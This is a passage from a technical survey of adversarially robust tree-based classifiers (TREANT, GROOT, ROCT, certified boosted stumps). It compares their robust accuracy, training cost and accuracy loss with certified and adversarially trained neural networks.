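For example, the lender's Tree A gives the applicant with debt of 0.48 a score of +2. Under logistic loss, the derivative for a correctly classified example with a margin of 2 has size 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12, so this applicant has little influence on the next tree. But raising debt to 0.50 changes Tree A's score to −2, where the derivative would have size 0.88. Training therefore gives the applicant about a seventh of the weight it would give if it used the score after the attack.

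A random forest doesn't have this problem, because its trees train independently. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Chen's heuristic did indeed help forests more reliably than boosted trees. The study tuned each method's settings and then measured robust accuracy with exact search:

| Dataset | Boosted, natural | Boosted, robust | Forest, natural | Forest, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
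| Wine | 84% | 87% | 86% | 88% |
| Malware | 45% | 46% | 41% | 57% |
| Ionosphere | 80% | 80% | 83% | 88% |
| German credit | 66% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Payment fraud | 3% | 41% | 10% | 73% |
| Income (Adult) | 81% | 85% | 84% | 85% |

Robust XGBoost raised robust accuracy by 38 points on the fraud data. On German credit and income, robust and ordinary accuracy both rose by four points, so the models became more accurate but no harder to fool. The researchers concluded that the method brought no improvement and were "unsure why", which is too harsh for the fraud data.

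The dependence between boosted trees could explain the difference, but so could tuning. The natural boosted models had lower ordinary accuracy than the natural forests on all six datasets, which suggests that their settings were poor. The fraud results look especially sensitive to tuning. The researchers chose the attack budget to reduce an ordinary forest's accuracy by about a tenth, but the accuracy of the forest they finally tested fell from 77% to 10%.

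## Faster and optimal robust trees: TREANT, GROOT and ROCT

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, robust splitting lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on cod-rna and not at all on handwritten digits. Part of that loss comes from making the trees robust at all, but the training method may have added to it. Chen's method only approximates the worst case at each split and, like all greedy training, never revises a split. Later methods remove these shortcuts, so their results give some idea of how much each one lowers accuracy.

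### TREANT: minimising the loss under attack

In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) describe the attacker with rules instead of a norm. Each rule names a feature, the values at which the rule applies, the amount an attacker may add, and how much of the attacker's total budget this uses. The attacker can apply rules in any order within that budget. For credit-card data, one rule lets an attacker raise the recorded credit limit by 20,000 Taiwan dollars if it is below 200,000. Rules can express one-way changes and changes of category, which a norm can't. They fit an L-infinity limit poorly, because all features share one budget.

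When rules limit the attacker, the largest step is not always the best one. Suppose a rule lets the attacker add up to 3 to any value between 6 and 10, at most twice, and the attacker wants to push a value of 9 above 12. Adding 3 first gives 12, which is not enough and is too high for the rule to apply again. Adding 1 first gives 10, which is still in range, so the attacker can then add 3 to reach 13.

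TREANT minimises the *loss under attack*, the sum over the training examples of the largest loss that any permitted change can cause. For each candidate threshold, it separates the undecided examples (Chen's ambiguity set) from those that always go left or always go right. If the two leaves predict a and b, the loss under attack is

The total loss is the sum of the left group's loss at a, the right group's loss at b, and, for each undecided example, the larger of its two losses.

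With squared error and other common losses, this function is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. A numerical solver can therefore find the best a and b directly, without Chen's four-case approximation.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with seven training examples whose targets are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. A threshold puts the three lowest on the left, but the attacker can push the example with target 0 to the right:

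| Tree | Left leaf | Right side | Loss without attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Robust split | −1.5 | 1.6 | 3.39 | 3.7 |
| Robust split, then a careless second split | −1.5 | 1 and 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Robust split, then a TREANT split | −1.5 | 1.5 and 2 | 3 | 3 |

The second split was meant to help but made things slightly worse. It divides the right side, where training placed the example with target 0, and puts that example in a leaf with one of the 2s. The leaf predicts their average, 1, so the example's loss there is 1. The attacker now does better by leaving the example on the left, where its loss is 2.25.

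To prevent this, TREANT passes conditions from a node to its children. The branch that received an undecided example must keep that example's loss at least as high as it would be on the other side. Here the new leaf must predict at least 1.5. The attacker can get a loss of 2.25 from this example anyway, so lowering its loss in this leaf would not help, and the leaf can fit its other example better instead.

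The children also inherit a record of how much of the limit the attacker has already used on each example. The record doesn't include the sizes of earlier changes, so TREANT tests each changeable feature at most once on any path. This restriction can reduce accuracy even when robustness doesn't require it. TREANT's forests can also lose accuracy unnecessarily, because each tree is trained against an attacker who uses the whole limit on that tree alone.

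Calzavara and colleagues tested a forest of TREANT trees against their own implementations of adversarial boosting and Chen's method. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, when training and attack both use the highest spending limit:

| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Chen's method | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
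| Income (census) | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Wine quality | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Credit-card default | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Malware | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On the income data, Chen's method did little better than chance. Without an attack, TREANT lost only a little performance. Part of its lead over adversarial boosting may come from using a forest, because ordinary forests also withstood these attacks better than ordinary boosted trees.

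On the wine quality data, TREANT hardly used residual sugar or volatile acidity, two features the attacker could change, while both rival methods relied on them. It still used alcohol content, which the attacker could also change, because that feature was too informative to drop. How much accuracy a model loses by being made robust therefore depends on whether the features the attacker can't change carry enough information, as they probably did for Zaro's intrusion detectors.

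Results from an earlier method by the same group suggest that robust training can even improve performance when there is no attack. In *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019) trained boosted trees on a smooth approximation of the loss under attack. On income data, their method had an F1 score of 0.710 without an attack, compared with 0.693 for ordinary boosting, and 0.658 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.630. Like Chen and colleagues, they suggest regularisation as the reason, but one dataset and one split are weak evidence for that.

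### GROOT: a formula for the worst case

TREANT is slow because it runs a solver for every candidate threshold. Daniël Vos and Sicco Verwer of Delft University of Technology present GROOT, an algorithm that replaces the solver with a formula, in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*.

GROOT scores splits using Gini impurity. If a share p of a group belongs to one class and a share q to the other, the group's impurity is 1 − p² − q². This is 0 if all members belong to one class and 0.5 if the classes are equally common. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by size, and lower is better. GROOT looks for the split whose score is lowest after an attacker has raised that score as far as possible.

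As with information gain, the attacker aims for the same mix of classes on both sides. N₀ and N₁ are again the numbers of class-0 and class-1 examples at the node, and L₀ and L₁ are the numbers that stay on the left whatever the attacker does. If the attacker places y ambiguous class-0 examples and x ambiguous class-1 examples on the left, the mixes are equal when

(L₀ + y)/N₀ = (L₁ + x)/N₁.

Vos and Verwer proved that the score is concave in x and y and reaches its maximum along this line. GROOT takes the point on the line closest to the unattacked arrangement and rounds it to whole numbers. This step takes the same time no matter how many examples are ambiguous.

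Suppose a lender has ten applicants who repaid and ten who defaulted, placed around a debt threshold as follows:

| Position | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Safely below | 5 | 1 |
| Just below | 2 | 2 |
| Just above | 2 | 2 |
| Safely above | 1 | 5 |

The alternative is a threshold for missed payments, with six repayers and three defaulters below it, four repayers and seven defaulters above it, and nobody close enough to cross. Its impurity is 0.455 whatever the attacker does. For the debt threshold, the impurity depends on who moves:

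| Attacker's move | Below (repaid, defaulted) | Above (repaid, defaulted) | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 0.420 |
| All ambiguous applicants go below | 9, 5 | 1, 5 | 0.405 |
| All ambiguous applicants go above | 5, 1 | 5, 9 | 0.405 |
| All ambiguous applicants switch sides | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 0.420 |
| Repayers go above, defaulters go below | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0.500 |

The four-case approximation covers only the first four rows, so it scores debt at 0.420 and ranks it above missed payments. GROOT's formula gives x = 4 and y = 0, the last row, so GROOT selects missed payments. If the lender approves everyone below the threshold, the debt rule is right for 70% of applicants without an attack but only 50% under attack, while the missed-payments rule is right for 65% in both cases. The five-point loss in ordinary accuracy comes from robustness itself, at least for a tree with one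 split.

The formula gives the exact worst case only if the attacker can make the mixes on both sides of the split equal. If too few applicants are ambiguous, GROOT cuts x and y back to their limits separately, which can understate the damage. Suppose four repayers are safely below a threshold, four repayers and two defaulters are just below it, and two repayers and eight defaulters are safely above it. The published procedure gives an impurity of 0.451, but an attacker can reach 0.476 by moving only the four ambiguous repayers.

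After each split, GROOT moves the calculated numbers of randomly chosen examples across the threshold and trains the children on the result. Unlike TREANT, it doesn't pass conditions down to the children, so a later split can still give the attacker a better option.

#### Choosing what the attacker can do

Users set a separate limit on how much each feature can change. They can freeze a feature, allow it to change in one direction only, or allow different amounts up and down. They can also specify that only malicious examples change, which suits a spam filter.

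Another setting, ρ, is the share of examples within reach of a threshold that the attacker can move across it during training. If eight examples are within reach and ρ is 0.25, the attacker can move only two. A low value makes sense if few malware authors try to evade detection. Vos and Verwer's comparison used ρ = 1, which lets the attacker move every example within reach, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a lower value would preserve.

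#### What the better score gains

Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets and calculated their exact robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The table gives some of the results, in per cent:

| Dataset | Examples | Natural | Four cases | GROOT | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 34.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 34.0 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
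| Wine quality | 6,497 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 68.1 | 67.0 |
| Climate simulations | 540 | 74.8 | 84.4 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Sonar | 208 | 4.9 | 33.6 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| Average of all 14 | | 55.9 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 76.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering the attacker at all. The four-case approximation adds 19 points to the natural trees' average, and GROOT adds two more, though some of that gain may come from its larger choice of thresholds. At this budget, none of the sonar trees does better than always predicting the more common of the two classes, which is right at least half the time.

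GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT and about as fast as the four-case method. Calzavara and colleagues had found TREANT only three times slower than Chen's method on the wine quality dataset, but they used their own implementation of Chen's method.

### ROCT: choosing the whole tree at once

GROOT and TREANT are still greedy, and a greedy method can fail completely. Suppose applicants default when exactly one of debt and missed payments is high. Splitting on either feature alone leaves the same mix of repayers and defaulters on both sides, so no first split looks worthwhile, although a two-level tree could separate the classes perfectly. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) reports that GROOT and TREANT both failed in tests on data of this shape. The paper's method, ROCT, chooses all the splits and leaf labels together.

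Robust training normally nests one optimisation inside another, because training minimises the loss after an attacker has maximised it. ROCT needs only the minimisation, because an attacker can fool a single tree exactly when a permitted perturbation can move the example to a leaf with the wrong label. ROCT therefore minimises the number of training examples that can reach such a leaf.

The program has variables for each node's feature and threshold. It also has two variables for each example at each node, "can go left" and "can go right", and both can be true. It counts an error if an example can reach a leaf with the wrong label.

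Vos and Verwer give an example with three points, A = (0.2, 0.2), B = (0.5, 0.8) and C = (0.8, 0.3), and a budget of 0.2. A belongs to one class, B and C to the other. If a tree with one split tests whether the first feature is below 0.5, A always goes left and C always goes right, but an attacker can move B into either leaf, so B counts as an error. No other single split does better. The error comes from the limit on depth, since a tree with two levels can classify all three points correctly under attack by testing the second feature at 0.55 and then the first at 0.5.

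A general-purpose solver then searches for the best tree. Vos and Verwer tried mixed-integer programming and maximum satisfiability, in which a solver satisfies as many logical conditions as it can. Each extra level of the tree doubles the size of the program, and the solving time grows exponentially in the worst case.

### A limit for every classifier

Vos and Verwer also calculated an upper limit on robust accuracy that applies to any two-class model, including a neural network. If an attacker can move two examples from different classes to the same point, no model can classify both correctly under attack, because it gives that point only one label. With an L-infinity budget of ε, this happens whenever the examples are at most 2ε apart.

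Counting these conflicts can overstate the number of unavoidable errors. If one defaulter conflicts with three repayers, a model can resolve all three conflicts by misclassifying the defaulter. The minimum number of errors is the size of the smallest set of examples that includes at least one from every conflict. By a theorem of graph theory, this equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no member, which a computer can find quickly.

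The same reasoning gives the best leaf labels for a tree whose splits are fixed. In such a tree, two examples from different classes conflict if they can reach the same leaf. Relabelling a greedy tree this way is much easier than searching for a new one.

The limit can be used to identify badly chosen budgets. With a budget of 0.1, no model can do better on the blood-transfusion data than always predicting the more common class. GROOT had been tested with this budget, and the natural tree matched the robust ones. The top scores were all 76.9%, and the more common class makes up 76.2% of the data, so the trees had probably learned little more than to predict that class. Vos and Verwer had originally attributed the result to features whose values lie far apart.

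A high limit doesn't mean a good robust model exists, though. For diabetes, Vos and Verwer's smallest budget, 0.05, gives a limit of about 91%, but every robust tree they list scored 64.9%, about the same as always giving the more common answer. With no attacker, the limit would be 100%, yet ordinary boosted trees reach only 77% on these data. Much of the gap therefore reflects how hard diabetes is to predict.

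### How close greedy trees come

Vos and Verwer compared the methods on eight datasets with 277 to 6,497 examples. They used three budgets per dataset, spaced between the point where the attacker has no effect and the point where only a constant answer works. Each method had 30 minutes per run. The average robust accuracies on test data were:

| Method | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 38.8% |
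| TREANT | 69.2% |
| GROOT | 72.6% |
| ROCT, mixed-integer program | 72.0% |
| ROCT, maximum satisfiability | 72.9% |
| ROCT, mixed-integer program starting from GROOT's tree | 73.5% |

The best version of ROCT averaged 0.9 points higher than GROOT, which is less than the standard error of either average. The two tied in 15 of the 24 tests, while ROCT won six and GROOT won three. TREANT's average understates how well its trees did, because TREANT often ran out of time and Vos and Verwer then scored a constant prediction in place of a tree.

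ROCT can prove that a tree is optimal on the training data. On that data, GROOT usually came within 5% of the best possible score. It reached at least 92% of that score in all cases but one, where it reached about 87%. Even with two hours per tree, the solver could prove optimality only up to depth 2 for most datasets, and up to depth 4 for some. In some cases an optimal tree with one or two levels already came close to the limit for all classifiers, so neither a deeper tree nor a different kind of model could have done much better.

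For trees of depth 3, the satisfiability solver found good solutions fastest. The mixed-integer program took about 10 seconds to catch up when it started from GROOT's tree and about 1,000 seconds when it started without one.

Greedy training therefore seems to account for only a small part of the loss on small datasets with shallow trees. The comparison is weaker evidence about ensembles, because ROCT trains only single trees. It also measures accuracy under attack without showing how much ordinary accuracy the robust trees lost.

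### Forests with tuned settings

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports both kinds of accuracy for forests. Its budgets are small, and each method could train with a different budget from the one used in the test. Each entry gives ordinary accuracy, then robust accuracy, then training time:

| Dataset | Test budget | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
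| Wine | 0.05 | 97%, 86%, 0.08 s | 97%, 86%, 0.4 s | 91%, 77%, 9 min |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58%, 41%, 0.6 s | 59%, 58%, 3.2 s | – |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92%, 83%, 0.15 s | 94%, 92%, 0.5 s | 91%, 88%, 48 min |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73%, 70%, 0.04 s | 70%, 69%, 0.6 s | 69%, 66%, 24 min |
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 77%, 10%, 0.3 s | 77%, 76%, 2.5 s | – |
| Income (Adult) | 0.0033 | 85%, 84%, 0.3 s | 85%, 84%, 0.6 s | – |

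GROOT lost ordinary accuracy only on German credit. On the fraud data, it raised robust accuracy by 66 points without losing ordinary accuracy. The attacker's budget there is so small that thresholds probably need to move only slightly to be out of reach. This fits the earlier evidence that too large a budget caused part of the accuracy loss on cod-rna.

TREANT did worse than the ordinary forest on wine and German credit, and it couldn't finish on the larger datasets. Its slowness also limited tuning. Each forest took 48 minutes on ionosphere, so the 48 hours allowed for tuning, training and verification left room for about 60 attempts. The attacker model may also have hurt TREANT's results, because its rules don't naturally describe an L-infinity budget. Vos and Verwer got good results from TREANT only after they restricted each rule to one use per feature.

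GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while the TREANT forest for the ionosphere data, which was slow to train, took up to 1,000 times less time to verify than to train. Most of the time needed to tune a GROOT forest for proven robustness is therefore spent on verification. A certified boosting method was the most robust overall, but it took 47 minutes to train on the fraud data.

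Training can also make a forest more robust without modelling an attacker. *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting* (Buijs, 2020) changed the split score so that regions labelled harmless stay small, pure and far from malicious examples. Compared with the best existing method, the single trees were 3.17% more accurate but 5.5% less robust, measured by the L1 distance an attacker had to move malicious examples. The forests were 2.37% more accurate and 2.87% more robust, so the existing method gave up at least some accuracy in forests unnecessarily.

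In the table below, the accuracy cost is the loss of ordinary accuracy compared with a natural model. The times for the first three methods are for forests and come from the 2025 efficiency study.

| Method | Attacker model | Guarantee | Running time | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's robust splitting | L-infinity budget | None | 0.2–4 s | Up to 2 points in forests with small budgets; up to 8.5 in boosted trees with large ones |
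| TREANT | Rules with costs and a spending limit | In a single tree, no new split raises the training loss under attack | 9–48 min on small datasets; unfinished on large ones | Slight in its own tests; 1–6 points in the efficiency study |
| GROOT | Separate limits for each feature; one or both classes move | Exact worst case for one split if the attacker can equalise the class mix; none for the whole tree | 0.4–3.2 s | None on five datasets, 3 points on one |
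| ROCT | Separate limits for each feature | Best possible single tree of a given depth on the training data, if the solver finishes | 30 min allowed; proofs mostly up to depth 2 | Not measured |

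## Boosted trees with guarantees, compared with neural networks

Robust XGBoost and GROOT guard against an attacker one split at a time, and ROCT handles only single trees. Andriushchenko and Hein instead train a boosted ensemble so that each new stump or tree lowers the whole ensemble's loss under attack. They compared their models with provably robust convolutional networks on three image datasets.

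### Choosing a stump for the worst case

The method uses exponential loss, so an example with margin m has a loss of e^(−m). Adding a stump multiplies that loss by a factor that depends on the new stump, so the existing loss acts as the example's weight in choosing the stump. Andriushchenko and Hein compute this weight from the lowest margin an attacker can reach, whereas ordinary boosting computes it from the unaltered example.

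Suppose an attacker can change an applicant's margin from +2 to −2 by raising the applicant's debt. Robust XGBoost largely ignores such applicants. When evaluating a new stump on another feature, ordinary boosting gives this applicant a weight of e^(−2) = 0.14, while this method gives a weight of e² = 7.4.

A new stump f tests feature j at a threshold b and has one score for each side. An L-infinity attacker can treat each feature separately, so the worst cases for all other features stay as they were, and only feature j needs a new calculation:

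lowest margin = Σ (Gₖ for every k ≠ j) + lowest value of y·[gⱼ(xⱼ + δ) + f(xⱼ + δ)] with |δ| ≤ ε.

Gₖ is the lowest contribution the attacker can force from the existing stumps on feature k, and gⱼ is the sum of the existing stumps on feature j. The old and new stumps on feature j share one minimum because the attacker must pick one value for that feature.

For any fixed move by the attacker, the loss is a convex function of the new stump's two scores. The loss under attack is the maximum of these functions, so it is also convex, and any local minimum is also a global one. Training can therefore adjust one score at a time until changing either one no longer lowers the loss. Training repeats this for thresholds slightly more than ε above or below each training value. If neighbouring thresholds tie, it takes the middle of the range. The feature, threshold and scores with the lowest total loss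 define the best stump to add to the current ensemble, as measured on the training data.

### Adding up each tree's worst case

With deeper trees, the exact worst case is too slow to compute during training. Andriushchenko and Hein fall back on the crude bound from earlier, which adds up the lowest score each tree can give within the budget:

lowest value of Σₜ y·fₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ (lowest value of y·fₜ(x + δ)).

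On the left, one perturbation has to serve against all the trees. On the right, each tree faces its own.

The bound can be loose even with just two trees that have one split each. Suppose an applicant with debt of 0.40 should be approved, and an attacker can change the debt by up to 0.10. The first tree gives +2 if debt is below 0.45 and −1 otherwise. The second gives −1 if debt is below 0.35 and +2 otherwise.

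| Debt after the attack | First tree | Second tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to just under 0.35 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.35 to just under 0.45 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Each tree's own worst case | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A debt cannot be both below 0.35 and at least 0.45, so the total never falls below +1 and the applicant is safe. The bound of −2 is too low to show this. A method that trains on the bound would assign the applicant a loss of e² = 7.4 instead of the true e^(−1) = 0.37, and would probably look for a different second tree. Training on the bound therefore steers away from ensembles whose trees cannot all reach their worst cases on the same input, which are the ensembles where the bound is loose.

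The bound also keeps training manageable because it reduces the worst cases of all earlier trees to one number per example. The new tree grows from the top down. At each node, if an attacker can send an example either way, the algorithm counts it on whichever side is worse and passes it to both children.

As with TREANT, a later split can still raise the loss under attack. Andriushchenko and Hein deal with this by pruning the finished tree from the leaves upwards until the bound on the total training loss is lower than it was before the tree was added, whereas TREANT passes conditions down to the children. In the extreme case, only the root's split remains, and it is certain to lower the bound. Each new tree therefore reduces an upper limit on the training loss under attack, a guarantee that Chen's method lacks. However, training time grows with the square of the number of examples, while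 XGBoost's grows only slightly faster than linearly.

### Clean and robust errors

Andriushchenko and Hein tested the method on eight two-class tasks, with trees of depth 4. They used exact search for the robust errors of the trees and their own exact calculation for the stumps. All figures are percentages:

| Task | Budget | Natural trees, clean / robust error | Robust stumps, clean / robust error | Robust trees, clean / robust error | Fast bound for robust trees |
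|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 5.1 / 10.9 | 0.7 / 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 27.3 / 31.8 | 27.3 / 35.7 | 35.7 |
| RNA (cod-rna) | 0.025 | 3.4 / 37.6 | 11.2 / 22.6 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 21.4 |
| 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 / 90.7 | 0.7 / 3.6 | 0.2 / 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 0.7 / 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7 / 99.8 | 5.7 / 10.8 | 3.6 / 8.0 | 8.1 |
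| 100 km/h against roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9 / 6.0 | 2.0 / 6.7 | 2.6 / 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 30 against 70 km/h | 8/255 | 14.2 / 31.4 | 12.9 / 27.6 | 13.8 / 20.9 | 21.4 |

The robust trees had a lower robust error than Chen's method on all eight tasks. They also beat adversarial training, which left a robust error of 15.1% when classifying "2" against "6". In most research on neural networks, adversarial training instead beats provable methods when researchers measure robustness by attack. Andriushchenko and Hein think the tightness of the bound explains the difference. Training on adversarial examples accounts for only some of the damage an attacker can do, while a tight bound covers all of it and overstates it only slightly.

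The bound was useless for natural trees on "2" versus "6", but for the robust trees it was never more than half a percentage point above the exact error. Training on the exact loss helped little even for stumps, whose exact worst case is easy to compute. Stumps trained on the bound came within about two percentage points of those trained on the exact loss and took a quarter of the time to train.

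The guarantee covers only the norm used in training. Wang and colleagues extended the method to other norms and found that stumps trained on Fashion-MNIST's clothing images to resist L-infinity changes became only slightly more robust to L1 changes.

For ten classes, Andriushchenko and Hein trained ten ensembles, each separating one class from the rest. Each ensemble was trained against its own worst-case change to the image, although a real attacker has to use the same altered image against all of them. The bound was looser in this setting. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the robust error was 12.5% by exact search and 15.8% by the bound. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.1, the figures were 23.2% and 25.9%. But computing the bound for the MNIST test set took 4.6 seconds, compared with 5.5 days for exact search.

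Both exact errors are less than half those of Chen's robust models. Part of that gap may come from tree depth, since Chen's trees had 8 levels and these had up to 30.

### The comparison with certified networks in 2019

Robustness proofs also exist for neural networks, but the ones that are quick to compute give looser bounds than they do for trees. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. Suppose two units both copy an input that can vary from 0.3 to 0.5, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the computed range is −0.2 to 0.2 because the method ignores that both units depend on the same input. Adding the worst cases of separate trees introduces the same error once, while interval bound propagation can introduce it at every layer.

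Andriushchenko and Hein took the networks' results from the literature. A model's true robust error lies between its error under attack and its certified error:

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean error | Error under attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Network, convex relaxation | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| | Network trained for easy verification | 2.67% | 7.95% | 19.32% |
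| | Robust trees | 2.68% | 12.46% | 12.46% |
| | Network, interval bounds | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Network, convex relaxation | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| | Network with enlarged linear regions | 14.50% | 26.60% | 30.70% |
| | Robust trees | 14.15% | 23.17% | 23.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Network trained for easy verification | 59.55% | 73.22% | 79.73% |
| | Network, convex relaxation | 71.33% | – | 78.22% |
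| | Robust trees | 58.46% | 74.69% | 74.69% |
| | Network with a learned verifier | 59.38% | 67.68% | 70.79% |
| | Network, interval bounds | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and lorries.

By certified error, the trees come second of four on MNIST, first of three on Fashion-MNIST and third of five on CIFAR-10. Some of these placings depend more on the proofs than on the models. The easily verified network on MNIST has a true robust error between 7.95% and 19.32%, so it may well have been more robust than the trees. The figures also don't settle whether the same network design was more robust than the trees on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST the trees' lead is real, because attacks alone fooled both networks on more than 23.17% of the images, which is the trees' certified error. The interval-bound networks were clearly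 better than the trees on both datasets where the table includes them.

The amount of computation the proofs require has little effect on the comparison. According to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), the published errors for interval-bound networks were computed with slow solvers, not with the intervals alone. The trees' MNIST and Fashion-MNIST figures also came from exact search. With the fast bound, the trees would rank the same on both datasets.

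Andriushchenko and Hein concluded that provable training had restricted convolutional networks so heavily that they performed no better than trees that test one pixel at a time. That seems right, but it concerns only how much provable training limited networks in 2019. The table leaves out networks that resisted attacks well but had no proof of robustness, so it could not show that trees and networks were equally hard to fool. Using images also put the trees at a disadvantage. Andriushchenko and Hein recommend their method mainly for tabular data, but research on certified networks had no standard tabular datasets to compare with.

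### How the comparison stands now

The gap between certified and attack-based results has since grown large. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a model can be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, and that an easily verified model can still be fragile. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained an MNIST network that withstood a strong set of attacks on 93.8% of the test images at a budget of 0.3. When they tried to prove its robustness on ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, the verifier succeeded on none.

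The next table shows robust *accuracy*, so higher is better. The tree figures are the 2019 results, and the two network columns mostly describe different networks:

| Dataset and budget | Robust trees | Best certified network | Best network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.5% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.3% | 40.4% | 75.3% |

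On MNIST, the certified figure is for a network that Melis and colleagues trained with a mixture of interval bounds and adversarial examples. The attack-based figure comes from *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training that also includes adversarially trained networks. The Fashion-MNIST figures are older and come from *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), which used a fairly light attack of 20 gradient steps.

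Most units in that network output the largest difference between an input and a stored value. If no input to such a unit changes by more than ε, its output can't change by more than ε either, and the same holds for a stack of them. If the network consists only of these units and the winning class leads by more than 2ε, a single run proves the prediction safe. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) improved the training of these networks in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.3% to 40.1%. The best result in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.4%, from a related design called SortNet, so certified accuracy at this budget has hardly risen since 2021.

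The record for accuracy measured under attack on CIFAR-10 is much higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 adversarially trained networks, and the most robust keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Nobody has certified that figure, and a better attack could lower it. But to bring it down to the trees' level, that attack would have to find adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed on half of all test images.

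Certified networks are now ahead of the 2019 trees on all three datasets. These leads are proven, because the networks' figures are lower limits and the trees' figures are not underestimates. On Fashion-MNIST the lead is only 2.4 points. The tree results are seven years old, so part of the gap may exist because researchers have worked more on networks since then.

### Trees on raw pixels

Most of the trees' 74.7% robust error on CIFAR-10 comes from the 58.5% of images they misclassified even when unaltered. Of the images they got right, they still classified 61% correctly under attack, compared with 65% for the interval-bound network of 2019. The network's advantage therefore came largely from classifying more of the unaltered images correctly.

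The budget does not make the task impossible either. An attack could make two images identical only if they were within an L-infinity distance of 0.063, and Zhang and colleagues list the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes as more than 0.21. Vos and Verwer's upper limit on any classifier's accuracy under attack would therefore be 100% on these images.

A tree node compares one colour value of one pixel with a threshold. A cat may appear anywhere in the picture and in any colour, so almost no single value is much help in telling whether a cat is present. Convolutional networks apply the same pattern detector at every position, and trees have nothing equivalent. This weakness is less apparent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST because the digits and clothes are centred and similar in size.

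A low error rate can be misleading, as it was for the boosted trees trained to tell a 100 km/h sign from a roadworks sign. Natural trees misclassified only 0.9% of the test images, but the boosted trees relied on a few pixels and ignored almost all of the rest. Andriushchenko and Hein expect that shifting an image by several pixels would ruin the models' performance. Such a shift changes many pixels by a lot, so certificates for small L-infinity changes don't cover it.

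### What robustness cost in accuracy

On the eight two-class tasks, robust training raised the trees' clean error by 1.5 points on average. The largest increase was 4.6 points on diabetes, or seven of the 154 test examples. When Andriushchenko and Hein trained the trees against larger perturbations on three of these datasets, accuracy fell steadily, apart from a slight gain on sandals and sneakers.

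Robust models of both kinds had only slightly lower clean accuracy on MNIST than ordinary ones. Robust trees reached 97.3%, compared with 98.0% for the natural ensemble of Chen and colleagues. The certified network of Melis and colleagues reached 98.9%, while *CTBENCH* gives 99.5% for an ordinary network.

On Fashion-MNIST, certified networks at first lost far more clean accuracy. Provable training in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) lowered a network's clean accuracy from 90.6% to 78.3%. The 2021 network reached 87.9%. Robust trees reached 85.8%, compared with 90.3% for Chen's natural trees, an apparent loss of 4.5 points. That figure may be too high, because Andriushchenko and Hein measured only 85.6% for a robust model that Chen and colleagues had also reported at 90.3%. If the same discrepancy affects the natural model,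 robust training barely reduced the trees' accuracy.

For CIFAR-10, the tree side of the comparison is missing because the 2019 results include no natural trees. Networks lose more accuracy on unaltered images when the user needs a proof of robustness. The most robust network in Bunzel's list classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, while certified networks classify only about 55% correctly. Melis and colleagues trained two versions of the same seven-layer network. The version they could certify was 20 points less accurate on unaltered images than the adversarially trained one, and about five points less accurate under attack.

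## Well-separated data: when a classifier that partitions space stays fragile

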